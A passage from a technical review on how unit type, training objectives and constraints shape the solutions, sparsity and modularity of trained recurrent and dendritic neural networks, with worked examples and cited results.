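The two large studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found a difference between ReLU and tanh on a context-dependent task, and they looked for fixed points under different conditions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the noisy inputs to zero, whereas Tolmachev and Engel held motion and colour constant, using 50 combinations of input values and context. Fixed points found with both inputs at zero cannot show what happens when the irrelevant input is strong.

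Tolmachev and Engel add that a graph of fixed points doesn't show where those points are, so different circuits can share the same graph. The smallest example is a one-bit memory. In the table below, each unit moves gradually towards the value its rule gives.

| | One tanh unit | Two ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | z moves towards tanh(2z) | a moves towards max(0, 1 − 2b), and b towards max(0, 1 − 2a) |
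| Stable fixed points | z = 0.96 and z = −0.96 | a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 |
| Unstable fixed point between them | z = 0 | a = b = 1/3 |
| What holds the bit | the unit sustains its own activity | each unit inhibits the other |

Both networks store a bit, and both have the same graph, with two stable fixed points and an unstable one between them. The circuits differ because a single ordinary ReLU unit cannot store a bit. Tolmachev and Engel point out that three tanh units are enough for the three-channel memory task, while a ReLU network needs more. This difference in size is compatible with the earlier finding that the two kinds of network have similar graphs on that task.

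A small change in the curve can therefore rule out one circuit and make another easy to reach, but it doesn't always do so. Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, has a setting for how sharply it bends. Tolmachev and Engel find it hard to imagine a task on which a very sharp softplus would lead to a different solution from ReLU. As the bend becomes gentler, the curve approaches a straight line, and at some point the network can no longer solve nonlinear tasks, a loss they note could be gradual or abrupt.

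Comparing networks by their weights can give a different result from comparing them by their activity. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks. As the tasks became harder, independently trained networks became more alike in how their activity evolved but less alike in their weights, even after the researchers matched up the units as well as possible. Some weights also matter more than others. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) removed selected interactions from trained tanh networks and found that some solutions hardly changed while others depended on those interactions.

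Which level matters depends on what an analyst wants to predict. The graph is enough to tell how many memories a network holds and which transitions between them are possible, but analysts need the circuit to predict the effect of deleting a unit or giving the network an unusually strong input.

### Why trained networks tend to agree

Networks may reach similar solutions as much because of the training method as because of the task. Gradient descent tends to favour simple arrangements of fixed points and to reuse them across related tasks, which *KPFlow* (2025) and others call simplicity bias. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to overcome this bias in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They trained a standard tanh network, then a second one with a penalty whenever its activity could be used to predict the first's. A third network had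 to differ from both. The penalty did not apply to the part of the activity that directly produces the output, since all the networks had to get that part right.

The networks all had the same type of unit, but two of them solved the three-channel memory task differently. The standard network had the usual cube of stable fixed points. The second had no stable fixed points at the eight output states and relied on oscillating activity instead. Its output was slightly less clean under normal conditions, but the alternative networks sometimes did better than standard ones in difficult conditions, such as high noise.

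Very different solutions can also lie close to a trained network. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed a trained network's weights in small steps, choosing directions that hardly affect its output and correcting any change in output along the way. In a memory network with 64 tanh units, the eight fixed points disappeared. The network's state kept drifting within eight separate regions, but mostly in directions that do not affect the output, so the reported memories stayed steady.

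The same method changed the weights of an image-recognition transformer by only 1.3%. This made its internal representations less similar to the original's than an untrained network's were, yet its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that independently trained models may resemble one another because optimisers find only a narrow subset of the possible solutions.

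Standard training also seems to miss much of what is possible on tasks that depend on context. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out the options for networks that accumulate evidence along a line of fixed points. Suppose a pulse of evidence pushes the network's state in the direction i. Its lasting effect on the choice is s · i, where the selection vector s describes how the network's internal dynamics convert a push into movement along the line. Context can change this effect in three ways:

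- It can change the part of i that points along the line, which affects the choice immediately.
- It can change the part of i at right angles to the line, which affects the choice only after the network's dynamics have acted on it.
- It can change s, so that the network treats the same push differently.

Every solution is a mixture of these three. Rats that had all learned the task well used widely different mixtures, whereas networks trained in the usual way occupied only one corner of the range. Pagan and colleagues had to design networks to cover the rest.

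The training objective can matter as much as the type of unit. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies linear networks that must hold a number for a fixed time and then output it. The best network holds the number as slowly fading activity along one direction if small weights are the priority, but if low activity is the priority, it passes a faint signal through a long chain of activity patterns and amplifies it just in time for the output. Similar trends appeared in nonlinear networks.

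Penalising activity to make a network sparser and easier to read may also change its mechanism. In the low-activity networks, the patterns that varied most were not the ones with the most influence on the output, so an analyst who kept only the most variable patterns could discard ones that the output depends on.

Richer units do not guarantee a single solution either. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks whose units have adaptive time constants, and found several distinct internal structures for the same task and training objective. In the 2024 comparison of tanh networks, Huang and colleagues found that wider networks were more alike in their weights, their dynamics and how they handled longer trials when training was adjusted so that networks of every width changed their internal features to a similar degree. Without that adjustment,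 extra width can make the dynamics less consistent. Penalties that encouraged sparse or low-rank weights also made networks more alike in all three respects.

### Explaining one network by studying another

Changing a network's units to make it easier to analyse can therefore change the solution being analysed. An exact rewriting, such as replacing a bump unit with three equivalent ReLUs, is safe because the network still computes the same function. Training a new network with different units is riskier. Suppose an engineer wants to understand a tanh controller and trains a ReLU network on the same task because the ReLU network's fixed points can be calculated exactly. The engineer could analyse the ReLU network correctly and still wrongly predict that a strong irrelevant signal will cause the tanh controller to make errors, when in fact the signal would not affect it.

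This problem does not arise if the engineer deploys the ReLU network itself, because the explanation then describes the system that is running. But the engineer would lose the tanh network's resistance to strong distractions.

When one network is used as a substitute for another, agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because both were trained to perform well on those inputs. Unfamiliar inputs are a better test. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) used them to find differences between networks that had learned the same task, and linked those differences to the algorithms the networks had learned. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a test of this kind when ordinary models made the mistake it predicted.

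## Whether richer units make networks sparser and more modular

Sparse activity and separate modules can make a network easier to study, whatever their source. But anyone choosing a type of unit needs to know whether the unit itself produces them, because designers often build them in. Chavlis and Poirazi, for example, restricted the inputs of their dendritic classifiers before training, which can also be done with ordinary units. In Spieler and colleagues' ELM networks, by contrast, activity became sparser during training.

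### Active dendrites

A network that learns several tasks in turn usually forgets the early ones, because each new task overwrites weights that the others need. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, tried to prevent this with units that let each task use a partly separate group. Each unit computes an ordinary weighted sum of its input x. It also has several branches, which receive a separate context signal c that identifies the task:

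y = (w·x + b) × σ(uⱼ·c), where j is the branch with the largest |uⱼ·c|

Here uⱼ holds the weights of branch j, and σ is the sigmoid curve, which runs from 0 to 1. The branch can therefore only preserve the weighted sum or shrink it. Suppose the weighted sum is 2 and the unit has two branches. If their responses to the context are 3 and −1, the first branch is selected, σ(3) is 0.95 and the unit outputs 1.9. If their responses to another context are 0.5 and −4, the second branch is selected, σ(−4) is 0.02 and the unit outputs 0.04.

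Each layer then keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Training changes the incoming weights of only the active units, and it changes only the winning branch in each. Most of what the network learned for other tasks therefore stays unchanged.

In the first test, a simulated robot arm learned ten tasks at once, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. The context signal was the task's number, which the ordinary networks received as part of their input.

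| Network | Non-zero parameters | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Active dendrites | 7.4 million | 87.5% |
| Ordinary | 8.0 million | 76.6% |
| Larger ordinary | 9.2 million | 73.1% |

The gap was widest on the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it somewhere else (47.7% against 17.3%). Results varied a lot between runs, and when Iyer and colleagues compared only the best run for each of five starting points, the averages were 95.6% and 88.2%. The larger ordinary network has only 23% more parameters than the dendritic one, so this is a weak test of whether size could make up for the missing branches.

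In the second test, the networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. They trained on the tasks one after another and never revisited earlier ones. The context signal was the average training image for the task, and at test time the system chose the average closest to the new image.

| Active dendrites with | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
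|---|---|---|
| Task known during training | 94.6% | 81.4% |
| Task inferred during training | 94.3% | 76.9% |
| Task known, plus Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 91.6% |

The accuracy of over 90% on 100 tasks depends on Synaptic Intelligence, a separate method that slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

The dendritic network also beat a ten-layer ordinary network on ten tasks when each had about 35 million parameters. About 92% of the dendritic network's parameters were in its branches, because every unit gets a new branch with 784 weights for each task. At 100 tasks, the network has about 324 million parameters.

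### Branches, context or enforced sparsity?

The sparsity in these networks came from design choices, not from the branches. The designers chose k, which left 25% of units active in the robot experiment and 5% in the digit experiment. They also set 10% and 50% of the ordinary weights to zero in advance, respectively. Training determined which units were active for each task.

Iyer and colleagues charted how often each of 64 units was active for each task, and describe the groups of units used for different tasks as minimally overlapping. Enforced sparsity would by itself produce some of this low overlap. With 5% of 2,048 units active, about 102 are on at a time, and two sets of that size chosen at random would share only about five units. In the robot network, 700 of 2,800 units are on, and two random sets would share about 175. The chart still shows real specialisation, since most units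 were often active for only a few of the tasks, but a measure of overlap would need to be compared with these baselines.

In tests on the digit tasks, networks with branches but no enforced sparsity did better than chance, as did networks with enforced sparsity but no branches. Networks with both did much better. Adding branches raised accuracy slightly, while letting more units stay active reduced it sharply.

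The context signal probably matters more than the branches that receive it. In the digit experiment, the ordinary networks received only the 784 pixels as input, so they lacked the context signal as well as the branches. An older method, context-dependent gating, uses ordinary units and, for each task, switches on a group of them that the designer picked in advance. It did worse than active dendrites on many tasks, but slightly better when each method was combined with Synaptic Intelligence. However, unlike active dendrites, it requires the task's identity at test time.

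The formula also shows that a table can replace the branches once a network of this kind is trained. Each task has one context signal, so each unit's branches can produce only one scaling factor per task. For ten tasks involving digits, an analyst could replace 32 million branch weights with 40,960 numbers, one for each of the 4,096 units on each task, without changing any output. The branches help find those numbers during training, but each trained unit only multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a number from the table.

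That table is useful for interpretation because it lists the units with high values for each task. Silencing one task's units and checking whether the network can still perform the other tasks would show whether the groups are separable.

### Gates that discover the tasks

Active dendrites rely on a context signal that comes from outside the network. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, show that a network can sometimes work out the tasks for itself. Their model has two tables of weights and a gate for each:

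y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

Two tasks alternate in long blocks, and the network receives no signal indicating which task is current or when it changes. Training adjusts the gates c faster than the weights W. It also penalises negative gate values and keeps the gates' overall size close to 1.

At first, both tables of weights change every time the task switches. But if one gate is slightly more open, its table receives more of the correction and becomes better suited to the current task, while the other table changes less. A table that suits a task also makes its gate respond faster when that task returns. After several switches, each table handles one task and only the gates need to change. When Sandbrink and colleagues removed the penalties and the difference in speed, the network kept relearning both tables. It also took much longer to learn new tasks made by adding old ones together.

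The modules here come from constraints on the gates, since everything else in the model is linear. The designer still chooses the number of gates, and the tasks were artificial and required unrelated responses to the same input. The researchers extended the result to a nonlinear image network that switched between two tasks, but they call this extension a limited proof of concept.

### Receptive fields for expressive neurons

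A designer can also make wiring readable by giving each neuron a receptive field, a limited region of the input such as a band of sound frequencies. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) tests whether receptive fields still improve accuracy when the neurons are powerful. It uses ELM neurons, whose internal memory the designer can enlarge without changing the wiring.

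For recordings of spoken digits, each neuron received either 74 neighbouring frequency channels out of 700 or about the same number chosen at random. For hand gestures filmed with an event camera, each neuron received signals for one direction of motion or a random mixture. Every comparison used ten networks of each kind.

Aligned inputs generally helped, by up to 2.5 percentage points on spoken digits and 7.4 on gestures. The advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the frequencies or pixels, so it did not come just from having few inputs. The alignment also had to suit the task. Sorting inputs by direction of motion helped with gestures but not with pictures of objects, which the experimenters had moved in the same way for every class, while sorting by position in the image helped with the objects but not the gestures.

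Adorante and colleagues conclude that the advantage shrinks as neurons become more expressive, but their results show this clearly only for the most expressive neurons on one task. On gestures, the advantage was 4.6 points with 3 memory units per neuron, rose above 7 at intermediate sizes and fell to 2.5 with 21. On spoken digits, it was about one point with 3 or 5 memory units and practically zero with 8 or 10, but none of these four differences was statistically significant.

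They also tried to get receptive fields to emerge by giving every neuron all 700 frequency channels and adding an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the input weights and pushes many of them to zero. The remaining weights clustered in broad, overlapping frequency bands. In one network, 26 neurons lost all their sensory input. Accuracy improved to 1.2 points below that of the networks with built-in receptive fields, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the gap between training and test accuracy was still 4.5 points larger than in those networks, so the penalty was less effective at preventing overfitting than the built-in receptive fields were.

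### Less pressure towards readable wiring

Adorante and colleagues studied accuracy, not interpretability, but their results suggest that richer units could indirectly make networks harder to understand. A neuron that receives only low frequencies is easier to describe than one that receives 74 scattered channels. With less expressive neurons, orderly wiring improves accuracy, so an engineer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to choose it. If very expressive neurons do nearly as well with scattered inputs, that reason weakens, and finding orderly wiring during training also improves accuracy less.

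This inference comes from two tasks and one family of neurons, and it does not mean that rich units require messy wiring. In the tests of larger memories, aligned inputs were never significantly worse than random ones, so a designer can choose readable wiring without losing accuracy.

The same seems to be true of connections between neurons. In a further experiment, the researchers divided the neurons into modules by the inputs they received, and in the strictest version removed every connection between modules. The networks did not consistently perform better than ones with random connections, and the researchers conclude that the arrangement doesn't affect performance. This is encouraging for interpretability, because completely separate modules are much easier to analyse one at a time.

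### Dendritic normalisation

Another idea from dendrites makes sparse networks easier to train without making the units any richer. In biology, a neuron with more synapses usually has a larger dendritic tree, which weakens the effect of each synapse on the cell body. Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz (2021), in *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks*, copy this by dividing each weight by the number of connections its unit receives:

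w = s v / n

Here v is the weight before scaling, n is the number of inputs to the unit, and s is a constant shared by all units. With s = 20, a weight of 1 counts as 2 in a unit with 10 inputs and as 0.5 in a unit with 40. Units with many inputs therefore don't dominate the layer, and their effective weights change more slowly during training.

Networks with this scaling learned to classify digits and clothing faster than sparse networks without it, including when they had several hidden layers. Their connections also ended up spread more evenly among the hidden units. But the sparsity came from a separate procedure. It started with about 20% of the possible connections and, after each pass through the training data, replaced the weakest 15% with random new ones. Bird and colleagues improved the training of sparse networks, and a designer could use their scaling with ordinary units in any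 network made sparse for readability.

### Task clusters and the response curve

Even among simple units, the response curve can affect whether modules form. Neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 short tasks at once, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two signals. They then grouped the units by how much their activity varied within each task. In networks with softplus curves, the units formed more than ten clusters, each active in a different set of tasks.

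The clusters also affected how well the network performed its tasks. In two of the tasks, the network had to judge one kind of signal and ignore another. Silencing one cluster made the network fail at the first of these tasks without impairing its performance on related tasks. Silencing a second cluster did the same for the other task, and silencing a third, which both tasks shared, impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

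The researchers then trained 256 networks with different combinations of settings. More than 80% of the successful networks with ReLU or softplus curves had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh had only two, the smallest number the method allowed. Penalizing weights or activity made less difference than changing the curve. Replacing basic units with gated ones also made less difference, but the researchers could compare the two kinds of unit only with ReLU and softplus, because none of the basic networks with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks.

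The reason for the difference is unknown. Rectified tanh is never negative, so avoiding negative activity is evidently not enough. Its flat top might matter, but a sigmoid has one too, and Tolmachev and Engel found that sigmoid networks usually behaved more like ReLU networks than like tanh networks. They used different tasks and did not look for clusters, so the two results do not directly conflict.

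Training order also mattered. When the networks learned tasks one after another, with a method that protects important weights, far more units took part in both signal-judging tasks. Sequential learning led to separate modules in Sandbrink and colleagues' model but to more mixing in these networks, so training order has no single effect on modularity.

### Energy costs and units with one role

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) give a mathematical reason why simple units might each specialise in one thing. They consider networks whose units cannot have negative activity and are penalised for being active.

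Suppose two neurons represent two independent properties of an object, e₁ and e₂, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The neurons can mix the properties or take one each. In both cases, they need a constant to keep their activity from falling below zero:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4 | 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4 | 4.59 |
| Separate | e₁ + 1 | e₂ + 1 | 2.67 |

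Energy here is the sum of the squared activities. A mixed neuron needs a larger constant because both properties can lower its activity at once, and that constant adds energy all the time. If negative activity were allowed, neither version would need a constant, and both would have an energy of 0.67. Whittington and colleagues proved that when the total variance of the activity is fixed, the lowest-energy arrangement of this kind always gives each neuron at most one property.

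The proof covers only neurons whose activity is a linear function of the properties. A correction to a second theorem, about networks that receive mixtures of the properties, shows why this restriction matters. The correction describes four ReLU neurons that all respond to mixtures of e₁ and e₂ and use half the energy of the best linear arrangement. Four ReLU neurons that keep the properties separate would use exactly as much energy as these four, so minimizing energy does not favor the more readable version in this example.

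In experiments, however, the effect extended to nonlinear networks. Small networks with both constraints developed units that each had a single role, and removing either constraint led to units with mixed roles. Penalties that encourage sparsity did not have the same effect. Deep ReLU networks that had to undo a nonlinear distortion of their inputs had mixed units in their early layers and separated the properties only in later layers.

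The task also has to be separable. In a simulated navigation task, objects either moved between sessions or stayed in place. When they moved, the model developed one population of units for its own location and another for its position relative to the objects. When they stayed in place, location predicted where the objects were, and units that represented location also changed their responses near objects.

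A designer can apply both constraints to ordinary units by using ReLUs and penalising activity and weights, so richer units are not needed for this. In principle, a designer could also apply the same penalties to the outputs of richer units.

### When modular wiring does not produce separate jobs

The number of connections helps explain why the modules in Béna and Goodman's two-digit task specialised so weakly. Each module had 25 units, so 625 connections were possible in each direction between them. At a structural modularity of 0.4, about 69 of the 625 remained, which was more than enough for each module to learn about the other's digit. At 0.49, about six remained.

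The modules specialised more when they had fewer units or fewer connections between them. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit revealed a lot about the other. When both modules could see both digits, they divided the work mainly if each was too small to recognise both alone. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) cites a separate study of systems that combine the outputs of parallel modules. In that study, systems with well-specialised modules performed well, but training the whole system at once was not enough to specialise them well.

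These experiments used basic recurrent units. If the modules specialise because neither can do all the work alone, giving every unit more internal capacity could make specialising unnecessary, just as more expressive neurons seem to gain less from orderly inputs. Repeating the two-digit task with ELM neurons of different sizes would test this directly.

Specialisation also changed while a network was running. With unchanging images and many connections, each module specialised in its own digit until the modules first communicated, then immediately became less specialised. With noisy images, specialisation kept falling as the modules kept communicating. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules began to represent it, and the second module switched to its own digit only once that digit appeared. How specialised the modules seem can therefore depend on the time step at which an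 analyst measures them.
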